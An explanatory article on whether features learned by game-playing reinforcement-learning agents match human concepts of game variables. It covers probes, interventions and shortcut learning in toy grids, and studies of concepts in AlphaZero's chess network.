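# Do the features that game-playing agents learn match human concepts of game variables?

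## What it means for a feature to match a game variable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers have long used games to test it. An agent that learns Pong or chess this way receives the screen or the board as input and a score as feedback, but no explanation of what a ball or a threatened queen is. Human players think and talk in terms of these concepts, and whether the agent's neural network comes to represent them too is an empirical question. The answer affects how far people can trust the agent in situations it didn't train on, since two agents with equal scores may be responding to different parts of the screen.

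### A grid with a key and a locked door

A small example has all the necessary parts. An agent moves about a grid of squares that contains walls, a key, a locked door and a goal behind the door. In the version that *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) uses, the agent's input is the 5 × 5 block of squares in front of it, the direction it faces, and whether it holds the key. The complete situation at one moment, including everything outside that block, is the state. At each step the agent takes an action: it moves forward, turns left, turns right, or tries to open the door. It picks up the key by walking onto it. On reaching the goal it receives a reward of

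r = 1 − 0.9 × (T / T_max)

where T is the number of steps it took and T_max the number allowed. An agent that needs half the allowed steps earns 0.55. Picking up the key earns nothing, and neither does opening the door.

The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that it takes action a in state s. Many training methods also learn a value function, V(s), which predicts the total future reward from state s. V should be higher when the agent is two steps from the door with the key than when it is on the same square without the key. A neural network usually computes both the policy and the value function. It turns the input into successive lists of numbers, called activations, and turns the last list into action probabilities and a value estimate. Training starts with random connection weights and adjusts them gradually so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

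### Variables, concepts and features

A game variable is a quantity that is part of the game's true state or can be calculated from it, such as whether the agent holds the key or how many steps it is from the door. A human concept is a game variable or pattern that players name and reason with. To test for a concept, a researcher must write it as a function from states to values. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) defines a concept as a function that gives 1 for every state in which the concept is present and 0 for every other state, and uses "and", "or" and "not" to combine concepts into larger ones. A feature is a neuron in the network, or a direction in its activations (a fixed weighted sum of neurons), that responds to something about the game.

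Features match concepts to varying degrees. Jiang and colleagues measure a match by dividing the number of sampled states in which a neuron is active and the concept is present by the number in which at least one of the two holds. In an agent that had learned blackjack, one neuron scored 0.92 against the concept "my cards add up to between 17 and 21", and its outgoing weights favoured taking no more cards. Another neuron's best match was a formula combining high totals, no usable ace and a ten in the dealer's hand, with a score of 0.60. A search over formulas always returns a best match, so a match like this one is weak evidence that the neuron responds to anything a player would name.

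A network can represent the same information as a person in different terms, so the result can also depend on how the researcher defines the concept. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers can decode the board from its activations far more easily when they label each disc "mine" or "theirs" than when they label it "black" or "white".

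There are three separate questions to ask about any concept. Is it decodable, meaning that a simple model can predict its value from the agent's activations? Does the agent use it, so that changing the feature changes the agent's choices in the expected way? Does the match still hold when the game changes? Each question needs its own experiment, because answering one does not answer the others.

### Reading a variable from the activations

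The usual test of decodability is a linear probe, a small model that a researcher trains on the agent's activations while the agent itself stays fixed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the general form as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations, W and b are the numbers to fit, and g depends on the kind of answer. For a quantity such as the ball's height, g leaves its input alone and the probe is an ordinary linear regression. For a yes-or-no variable such as "key held", the probe is a logistic regression:

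p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the probability that the probe assigns to "yes". Suppose a layer has only two neurons. A researcher records them in four states and fits w = (4, −1) and b = −2.

| State | Key held? | Activations h | w · h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | (0.2, 0.9) | −2.1 | 0.11 |
| B | no | (0.4, 0.1) | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| C | yes | (1.5, 0.8) | 3.2 | 0.96 |
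| D | yes | (1.1, 0.2) | 2.2 | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies all four states correctly. For a new state with the key and activations (0.9, 0.5), it outputs 0.75, which is also correct.

Four right answers are very little evidence, though. If the labels were reassigned at random so that A and C counted as "yes" and B and D as "no", a linear probe would still succeed, because the second neuron happens to be high in A and C and low in B and D. With many neurons and few states, a probe can fit almost any labelling. Testing on new states removes most of this problem, but a probe that can tell from the activations which square the agent occupies may still memorise an answer for each square.

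Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured the effect in a language network. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech and, as a control task, to predict randomly assigned tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The more powerful probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, and it beat its control score by 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe. Its high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about the network. Researchers prefer linear probes largely for this reason.

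Besides random labels, *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists other control baselines, such as always guessing the most common answer and running the probe on a network with random weights. The random network matters in games because a board or screen already contains most of what a researcher wants to find, so only a score above that baseline counts as something the agent learned. Hammersborg and Strümke (*Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, 2022) trained agents on small chess boards and probed them with a method that other researchers had applied to the chess program AlphaZero. On random labels, their probes scored about the same as guessing. But on the 6 × 6 board, a probe could detect which side had more material before the agent had played any training games. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's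 size and to connections that carry the input forward past each layer.

The problem is extreme in the key grid, where the input includes whether the agent holds the key. A probe on the raw input would be perfect, so success on a later layer shows only that the network has kept the information. A ball's position in a video game is harder to read from the raw input. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) probed networks that had learned to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong, and scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. Probes for the ball's position scored −1.31 on raw pixels but 0.97 or more on the simulators' activations in Pong, so those networks had made the position much easier to read. A low score is harder to interpret. In one layer of a Breakout simulator, a linear probe scored −0.27 and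 a nonlinear one 0.91, so the layer did encode the ball's position, but not in a form that a weighted sum of its activations could recover.

### Changing the activations

Researchers train a probe separately from the agent, and Belinkov's main objection to probing is that the probe's score doesn't depend on what the network does next. Barez and colleagues give the example of information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. To find out whether the agent uses a feature, an experimenter has to intervene by changing the activation while the game runs and watching what the agent does.

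One kind of intervention erases the variable. It removes from the activations the part that lies along the probe's direction:

h̃ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

For state C above, h · w is 5.2 and ‖w‖² is 17, so the activations change from (1.5, 0.8) to about (0.28, 1.11). The probe's output falls from 0.96 to 0.12, which is also its output for every other state after the same edit. If the agent now leaves the door to look for a key it already has, that is good evidence that it was using the feature. If it still opens the door, the test is inconclusive, because the network may hold the same information in another direction or reach the same action in another way, as Barez and colleagues point out. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that removing a single direction is not a test of necessity, and its title gives the remedy of fitting a new probe to the edited activations to see whether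 the variable is still there.

Patching does the reverse. The experimenter records the activations in a state with the key, then runs the agent in a state without it and copies in the recorded component along w. If the agent then walks to the door without the key, the feature is enough to produce the behaviour. The baseline is a change of the same size in a random direction, because a large enough change in any direction may disrupt the network.

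Allchin (2026) ran a test of this kind in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, using a game of symbols. Each 0 or 1 in a string is added by either the agent or a random process, chosen by chance, and the agent earns a reward only if the finished string ends in 101. The hidden state is how much of the pattern is complete. A linear probe could read that state from the agent's activations. Editing the activations along the decoded direction switched the agent's action to the predicted one in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4% to 7% for a random direction. Only three of the five runs exceeded the random level. Agents with the same design and reward can thus differ in whether they use a decodable variable.

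A weaker check is to change the game state instead of the network. When Jiang and colleagues changed the blackjack player's total from 20 to 14, the neuron for high totals went from active to inactive and the agent switched from standing to taking a card. This fits their interpretation of the neuron, but the change also affected every other neuron that responds to the total, and those could have contributed to the switch. A stricter test would be to keep the total at 20 and turn off only that neuron.

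### Changing the game

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) tests agents in an altered game. In its Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, walks to the far end of the maze and must enter the goal of the same colour. It gets +1 for the right goal and −1 for the wrong one, and it can remember what it has observed. A person would remember the colour. Trained agents did well in the original maze, but they could no longer choose the right goal when the researchers added a patch of ice in the middle that made them slip between the upper and lower paths. During training they had settled on one path for each colour, so they could choose the goal from their position without remembering the signal. After they slipped on the ice, their position was no longer a reliable guide to the colour.

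Every path that the ice forced on the agent was possible in the original maze, so unfamiliar images or new rules at the goal cannot explain the failure, as they might in a harsher test. The score may fall because the feature stopped tracking the variable or because the policy stopped using it well. Running the original probe, without refitting, on activations from the altered game helps distinguish these two explanations.

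### Which claims the evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort evidence about neural networks with a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal claims. The bottom rung is association, or whether A and B go together. The middle rung is intervention, or whether changing A changes B. The top rung is the counterfactual, or whether B would have been different in a particular case if A had been. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

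Their worked example is a language model that refuses harmful requests, but the same reasoning applies to the key grid. An accurate probe for "key held" supports the claim that the variable can be decoded from that layer, but not that the agent uses it to decide, since some other variable could drive both the activations and the action. If patching the feature makes the agent try the door more often over a thousand test states, then changing the feature changes behaviour, on average, in states like those. This doesn't establish that the feature is the only mechanism for opening doors, because other features might have the same effect.

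A counterfactual claim is about a single occasion, such as the claim that the agent turned back at step 40 but would have gone on if this activation had been higher. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, because they depend on what else stays fixed. They are easier to test in games than in most settings, because an experimenter can often restore the exact state and run the network again with one number changed. It is still difficult to show that a feature was necessary.

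Researchers often write as if they had a higher level of evidence than they do. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on the inner workings of neural networks and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary, such as "encodes", than to unreliable findings. At any level of evidence, a result may not carry over to a changed game. For example, an intervention that works in the training maze may fail in another.

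### Why reward does not guarantee a match

Reward shapes the network's features only through the policy and the value function. Suau and colleagues note that a network computing these learns to ignore any input variable it does not need to estimate values or choose actions. If the key's colour affects neither, training does not push the network to represent it, and the agent plays just as well without a concept of key colour. Problems arise when a variable does matter but the network can use something else in its place.

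Suppose that in every state the agent visits during training, its location L determines whether it has the key (X), so that X = g(L) for some function g. If we replace X with g(L) in any policy that depends on X, the new policy takes the same actions in every visited state and collects the same reward. Further training on those states therefore cannot favour one policy over the other, and which one the network learns depends on things like its architecture and starting weights. Their actions differ only in states that the agent never visited in training. An agent that plays Pong by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball has learned a shortcut of this kind.

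*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) shows how an agent can create a coincidence like the one in the key grid by playing well. The game is a corridor of seven squares, numbered 0 to 6, with the key at one end and the door at the other. The agent starts on square 2, fetches the key and walks to the door for a reward of 1, less a small penalty for each step. When it moves at random, it has the key on 83.2% of its visits to square 6, next to the door. This rises to 99.9% when it picks the best move nine times out of ten. As the agent improves, it therefore meets fewer cases that could teach it to check for the key. An agent that goes by location alone will walk into the door even if it is placed on square 6 without the key.

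How strongly this happens depends on the training method. Some of Suau's agents learned from the Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the expected future reward after taking action a in state s. They did well from the usual start but badly from square 6. Others learned from the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), where V is computed from what the network has kept of the state, and they did well from both. The difference comes from how much each case changes the network's weights. For an agent that represents only its location and picks the best move nine times out of ten, heading for the door from square 6 has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. The corresponding advantages are 0.006 and −0.994, so the rare, informative case without the key changes the weights far more than the common case does. The advantage-trained agents also changed their action probabilities more when Suau flipped the key variable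 in the input. Most implementations of PPO, the widely used algorithm that trained the agents in these experiments, rescale the advantages in each batch of data, and that step undid the benefit. Suau draws no conclusions about larger games.

### Rare and late rewards

The reward in the key grid is sparse, because almost every step earns nothing, and delayed, because the reward for fetching the key arrives long after the agent fetches it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning From Raw Pixels in Doom* (2016) describes the typical difficulty, in which the agent may get zero for most of a game and a single good-or-bad signal at the end, and must then divide the credit among all its earlier actions. Working out which earlier actions or states were responsible for a reward is called credit assignment. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses a close relative of the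 key grid, describes that environment as hard both because the reward is so sparse and because the agent must complete several sub-goals in sequence before it earns anything.

Most agents also discount the future. They add up rewards as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with a discount γ slightly below 1, so that a reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its size. A reward of 1 that lies 1,000 steps away is then worth

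0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004 at γ = 0.99

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 at γ = 0.999

If the goal is 1,000 steps from the key, then with a discount factor γ of 0.99, having the key changes the correct value estimate by at most 0.00004 when the agent picks it up. An error that small is lost in training noise, so training does almost nothing to make the network form a feature for the key there. Near the door, having the key changes the correct estimate by almost the full reward, so a feature for it may well form there first. Raising γ strengthens the distant signal but makes the estimates noisier, because the sum includes more of what happens in between.

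Unrelated rewards in between make it even harder for an agent to learn which earlier action led to a later reward. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) uses a three-part game in which the agent can pick up a key for no reward, then does an unrelated task that gives rewards, and finally gets a reward of 5 for opening a door if it took the key. A comparison agent never learned to take the key consistently, but an agent with an added mechanism for linking earlier states to later rewards did. The mechanism's output jumped when the agent picked up the key.

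Allchin's symbol games show that credit assignment can fail even over short distances. In one game, the agent earns a reward if the finished string contains an even number of 1s. The agent sees every symbol and chooses about half of them, and training strings have at most 32 symbols. With a fairly weak training algorithm, the agent did no better than random play, and a probe for whether the running count was odd or even did no better than guessing. The likely cause is that a single later random symbol makes odd and even equally probable, so an early choice has no visible effect on the average outcome unless the agent already responds to later symbols. Discounting does not explain the failure, because a version that gave every step full credit for the final reward did no better. The network was also large enough, because the same design learned the count perfectly when Allchin trained it on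 the right answers. A stronger algorithm recovered part of the count.

Allchin then trained agents with the stronger algorithm on 153 new games of this general type. In 103 of them, no symbol merges two states, so the agent can never safely forget. In 86 of those 103 games, the probe recovered less than half of what it could have, and the same happened in 20 of the other 50. But only 2 of the 106 agents that failed the probe test reached 85% of the best possible reward. So a high score is fair evidence that an agent has learned the variable in games where playing well requires it. It is much weaker evidence in a game like Suau's corridor, where an agent can earn the same reward by using a stand-in for the variable.

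## Chess: human concepts in AlphaZero

In chess, the reward comes only at the end of the game, after dozens of moves, and the rules award no points for capturing a queen or keeping the king safe. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess under these conditions without seeing a human game. Chess players have named many concepts, and programmers have written many of these as exact formulas, so researchers could check AlphaZero's neural network for more than a hundred of them.

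### The network and its training

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the network as one function with two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position and θ is the set of connection weights. The policy output, p, is a list of move probabilities. The value output, v, is the predicted result, given as a number between −1 and 1.

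AlphaZero's input is a stack of 119 grids, each 8 × 8. For each of the last eight positions, twelve grids mark where the pieces stand, with one grid for each type of piece on each side. The other grids hold details such as castling rights. The network therefore receives the location of every piece, but nothing about what a piece is worth or which pieces it attacks.

The activations then pass through 20 layers. Each layer computes a change and adds it to what it received:

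z_(d+1) = z_d + f_d(z_d)

This addition lets information from the input pass through all 20 layers intact. Two small output networks turn the last layer's activations into p and v.

Older chess engines relied on human knowledge. Stockfish, a leading engine, scored a position as a weighted sum of features that programmers wrote by hand, including material (the total worth of each side's pieces), mobility and king safety. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules and a few settings, such as the typical number of legal moves. It learned the rest by playing 44 million games against itself. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72.

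The same design also learned Go and the Japanese game shogi. *Learning to Play* (2026) treats this as a sign of some general ability to learn, but points out that a network trained on one game cannot play another well. Any chess concepts in AlphaZero's chess network must have come from its training on chess.

### How one result labels every position

AlphaZero chooses its moves by tree search, looking ahead through possible moves with the network as a guide. For each move in training, it runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation favors moves that have a high probability from the network, a good average value and few earlier visits. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search adds that value to the average for every move along the path. If the simulation reaches the end of the game, the search uses the actual result instead.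 After all the simulations, the search converts the number of visits to each move into a probability, π.

Suppose there are three legal moves and the search visits them 600, 150 and 50 times. Then π is about (0.75, 0.19, 0.06). If the network's own probabilities were (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), training will move them towards the search's probabilities by reducing the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

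where z is the final result for the player to move: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The first term is the error in the predicted result. If the network predicted 0.1 and the player won, it is 0.81. The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. In the example it starts at 1.15 and would fall to 0.70 if the two matched exactly. The third term discourages large weights.

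Every position in a game can therefore supply two training targets, even though the game has only one reward. The reward is not discounted, so the result counts as much for the fifth move as for the last.

The result is a noisy label, because if a player blunders in a winning position and loses, all of that player's earlier positions count as losses, including the good ones. Minimizing squared error over many games moves v toward the average result from each position. The search gives more specific feedback, since it compares several moves from the same position. Near the end of a game, its simulations can reach checkmate. The network learns from these which positions are nearly won, and later searches can use that knowledge to evaluate moves earlier in the game. This solution to credit assignment requires exact rules to simulate, which many agents lack.

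AlphaZero's network is trained to predict game results and the outcome of the search, and neither target refers to a human concept. If the network learns to represent king safety, it does so because this helps it make one or both of those predictions.

### Probing for chess concepts

The main study of AlphaZero's features, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2022. In the journal version, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues took some concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8 and programmed 116 of their own. One simple concept has the value 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise.

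They drew positions from 100,000 games in ChessBase, a database of human play, and removed duplicates. For most concepts they trained a probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on another 30,000. Rarer yes-or-no concepts had smaller training sets, with at least 50,363 positions, and equal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples. The probes were linear or logistic regressions that minimised

(g(z_d) − c)² + λ Σ |w|

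where g(z_d) is the probe's prediction from layer d, c is the concept's true value and w are the probe's weights. The second part is a penalty that pushes many weights to zero, so that the probe has to rely on relatively few activations.

For numerical concepts, the score was R². For yes-or-no concepts, it was accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a probe with 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept at every layer and at many points in training. They plotted each concept's scores as a surface over training time and network depth, with the score as the height. The plots show what the network represents, when in training each concept becomes decodable and in which layers. They also include two baselines: layer 0, which is the raw input, and training step 0, when the network's weights are random. As a third control, they trained probes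 on random labels, and these probes scored zero everywhere.

A linear probe can predict some concepts well even from the raw input. For example, it can count a player's pawns by adding up the values in one input grid. Whether the player can capture the opponent's queen is harder to predict, because it depends on which pieces could reach the queen and whether anything stands in the way.

### What was decodable

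For many concepts, probes scored low on the raw input and on the untrained network, and scores often stayed low until about 32,000 training steps out of a million. After that point in training, scores rose steeply over the first layers and levelled off by about layer 10. Since they exceeded both baselines, training must have made these concepts more accessible.

The results varied a good deal between concepts, as these examples from the two versions of the study show.

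| Concept | Result |
|---|---|
| Number of pieces | Trivial to decode |
| Stockfish's total score for the position | R² above 0.75 |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Score rises throughout the network |
| Stockfish's material score | Harder to decode from later layers after about 100,000 steps |
| Stockfish's imbalance score, which adjusts for combinations of pieces | Decodable in early layers but not in the last |
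| Stockfish's threats score | Relatively low; rises during training and then falls |
| Pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop | Low |
| A few other concepts | Near zero |

AlphaZero may still represent threats even though the score for them fell. Stockfish's formula is only one way to measure threats, and a stronger player may weigh them differently.

The levelling off around layer 10 leaves much of the network unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers either select moves or compute features outside their list of concepts. They also split the activations into recurring patterns without using any labels, but could not explain most of those from the later layers.

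### Where the probes were wrong

McGrath and colleagues examined the most extreme 0.05% of errors that their best probe, at layer 10 of the fully trained network, made in predicting Stockfish's total score. In 12 of these cases, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score was, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange.

When Black's queen has just taken White's queen and White can take back, counting the pieces puts Black a queen ahead, although the two sides will be level after the next move. This mistake does little harm in Stockfish, because a separate part of the program plays out captures before using the evaluation function's score. AlphaZero has no such part, and its search may stop halfway through an exchange. McGrath and colleagues therefore suggest that its network has to look ahead a little itself.

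If they are right, the probe mispredicted Stockfish's score because the network had a better estimate of the position. They did not test this explanation directly, but the result for checkmate threats is consistent with it, since recognising such a threat requires looking one move ahead. There is also evidence from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), Jenner and colleagues found in 2024 that one of its networks had learned to look ahead.

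### Material first, king safety later

To see how the concepts relate to the network's judgement of a position, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from human concepts alone:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1, as in the network itself. Each weight in w measures how strongly a concept is associated with a high value, after accounting for the other concepts.

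They first used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives a piece's worth in pawns. Beginners usually learn that a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. AlphaZero's weights approached these values after about 128,000 training steps, although nobody had given it any piece values.

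The researchers then used six of Stockfish's broader concepts. At the start of training, no concept had a weight that differed reliably from zero. By 2,000 steps, material and space (how much territory a player controls) had weights that did. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps, but their weights did not grow much until about 32,000. Imbalance briefly had a small weight, which then fell back to almost zero. This fits the probes' failure to find imbalance in the last layer.

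Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, reached similar conclusions by watching AlphaZero play. He compared versions from four stages of training before he had seen the other results. He thought the version from 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely and lost pieces in complicated exchanges. The version from 32,000 steps beat it in all 100 of their games. But this later version misjudged attacks on the king, and it lost 79 games to the version from 64,000 steps, drew 20 and won one. Kramnik found that AlphaZero judged attacks better still by 128,000 steps.

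Hammersborg and Strümke found that their agent for a 4 × 5 board learned the concept of material first, then threats to the queen, then the possibility of checkmate. They argue that weak players win more or less by accident, and that having more pieces makes such accidents more likely. Material is thus a simple predictor of the result even when both sides play almost at random, so an agent that learns from results alone has a reason to learn it first. King safety presumably becomes informative only when the opponent can carry out an attack.

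The weights are still correlations, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't show causation. Players with more material often have more mobile pieces too, so a concept can help predict the value because it accompanies something else the network uses. Showing that AlphaZero uses king safety would require changing the relevant activations, as researchers have done with an AlphaZero-style agent for the board game Hex.

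### AlphaZero's openings and human history

If AlphaZero acquired the same concepts as people, it might also have discovered the same openings in the same order. Silver and colleagues had already reported that AlphaZero found the 12 most popular human openings by itself and played each frequently at some stage of training. McGrath and colleagues compared its development with the historical record, using the network's move probabilities without tree search.

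Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures the variety of first moves and is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread. White has 20 possible first moves, and the untrained network gave them nearly equal probabilities, for an entropy of 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, the average over several runs was 2.86 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about seven moves. Human play, by contrast, became more varied over time. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, White nearly always moved the king's pawn two squares, and the entropy was 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level play, equivalent to an even choice among three to four moves.

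McGrath and colleagues note that the comparison is uneven. The historical games come from many relatively expert players, while AlphaZero's record follows a single player developing from a beginner. The difference in direction is therefore weak evidence that humans and AlphaZero use different concepts.

The timing of AlphaZero's changes is more suggestive. Its opening move probabilities stayed nearly uniform for about 25,000 training steps, then shifted quickly. The combined probability of four popular replies to the king's pawn opening started at 20%, as expected for four moves out of 20, and rose to 80% between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps. Many concepts became decodable around the same time, and McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network needed them to recognise good openings. But both changes may instead have a shared cause, such as a general improvement in the network's predictions.

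Separate training runs did not even agree with one another. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. One develops a knight and leads to the Berlin defence, while the other advances the pawn on the edge of the board. After a million steps, four runs of AlphaZero gave them these probabilities:

| Training run | Knight move | Pawn move |
|---|---|---|
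| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Each of the four runs came to strongly prefer one of the two replies, with two runs favoring each. When moves are about equally good, the starting weights and chance events in training can evidently determine which one a run prefers. By contrast, the piece values and the order in which the main concepts gained weight came from averages over three runs.

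### Other positions and other networks

The probing tests used only positions from human games. Concepts that people find useful may be especially clear in such positions, and AlphaZero's own games could contain situations where its features do not match the human concepts. DeepMind did not release the network, so other researchers could not repeat the tests on AlphaZero itself.

*Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023) probed Leela Chess Zero networks with almost the same 20-layer structure as AlphaZero. It tested eight concepts and a set of random labels at 12 stages of training, and the results closely resembled those for AlphaZero. The AlphaZero findings are therefore unlikely to be specific to DeepMind's training runs.

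Hammersborg and Strümke's earlier study of small boards addresses the choice of positions, because it used positions from games between versions of their own agents, with some random variation in the moves. Probes still detected material, threats to the queen and possible checkmates. But being in check was only weakly decodable in the 4 × 5 agent, even though that agent drew almost all its games, which is the correct result with best play. The concept became decodable on the 6 × 6 board, and Hammersborg and Strümke think the difference has to do with how many moves are legal on each board. Whatever the reason, an agent can play a small game very well without a clear linear feature for a concept that every human player learns.

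Chess960 provides a harsher test. The pieces move as usual, but those on the back row start in a random order, which makes memorised openings useless. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) probes a chess network that, unlike AlphaZero, did not learn by self-play and plays without search. It has grandmaster strength in ordinary chess but is much weaker in Chess960. Probes trained on ordinary positions were also less accurate on Chess960 positions. The accuracy of the best type of probe fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts, which are squares where a knight is hard to drive away, and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre.

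Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract concepts, but the Chess960 positions may be harder to classify, or the probes may have had too few examples. There were only 40 Chess960 positions for each concept, and probes trained on Chess960 positions did no better on knight outposts, reaching 72.5%. The features were still informative after the change to Chess960, since guessing would give about 50%.

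Every study of this kind is also limited to concepts that people have already defined, either with a formula or by labelling examples. Chess has unusually many such formulas. In a post also titled *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a commentator on the Alignment Forum doubted that probing with hand-coded concepts would extend to less clear-cut subjects. Even in chess, a probe for a known concept cannot reveal one that people have never named. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) looked for such unnamed concepts in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

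## Chess: concepts that human players lacked

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) searches AlphaZero for concepts that people have never named. It uses M for the machine's knowledge and H for human knowledge. The overlap, M∩H, contains shared knowledge, such as the value of a queen. H−M contains knowledge that only people have, which probably includes how to exploit an opponent who is tired or short of time, since AlphaZero never played one in training. M−H contains knowledge that only the machine has.

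Schut and colleagues' best-known example of M−H comes from Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that surprised Lee and the commentators. A strong, surprising move does not prove that a program has a new concept, because the program may have calculated further than a person can. Schut and colleagues therefore exclude raw computing power from their definition of superhuman knowledge. The definition covers knowledge that people lack and new ways of reasoning with knowledge that people already have, so a familiar idea in an unfamiliar setting can belong to M−H.

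### From lines of play to a concept vector

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and includes nothing irrelevant. They represent it as a vector with one weight for each neuron in a layer of the network. They look for concepts that lead to a plan, and such concepts should appear over a sequence of moves, not only in a single position.

To find positions that might involve advanced concepts, the researchers compared two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, which means the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one. They kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions preferred different moves.

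From each position, AlphaZero's tree search supplies the line of play it prefers and a line it judges to be worse. If z_t⁺ and z_t⁻ are a layer's activations after t moves of the better and the worse line, the task is to

minimise Σ |v_i| subject to v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every t up to T

At every step, the vector must respond at least as strongly to the better line as to the inferior one. Schut and colleagues minimise the vector's total weight, which pushes most of its weights to zero. They also add inferior lines that branch off a move or more later. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reverse the requirement, so the vector must respond at least as strongly to the inferior line. The optimisation problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck on a solution that is only locally best.

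The inequality as written also holds for a vector of zeros, so it needs a margin. Each extra comparison then rules out some accidental solutions. Suppose that a layer has three neurons and that v · z⁺ must exceed v · z⁻ by at least 1. The better line's activations differ from the worse line's by (1, 0, −1.5) after one move and by (1, 0.5, 0.5) after two. For the first comparison alone, the solution with the smallest total weight, ignoring signs, puts −0.67 on the third neuron and zero on the others. This fails the second comparison, where the third neuron's difference has the opposite sign. The smallest vector that satisfies both, by the same measure, is (1, 0, 0).

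Many of the vectors come from AlphaZero's layer 19, which has 16,384 neurons. With that many neurons, some vector will nearly always fit, as with probes, so finding one is not evidence of a concept. Schut and colleagues expected many of their vectors to represent known concepts or to apply to only one position, and used two filters to remove these.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

If a vector represents a useful concept, examples of it should help a weaker player improve. To test this, Schut and colleagues collected other positions in which the same vector separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. Their student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest whose top move matched the final version's in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

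One student trained on the concept's positions, and a control student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The first student improved more, and after 50 passes through a small set it reached a level that had taken self-play 10,000 to 250,000 training steps. It also improved more than the control student when tested on random positions. The concept's positions may therefore have been better teaching material in general, in which case part of the gain had little to do with the concept. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

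The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. Schut and colleagues ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions in which the activations varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from k of these directions:

novelty = error with directions from human games − error with directions from AlphaZero's games

They kept a vector only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates and left fewer than 2% of the original vectors.

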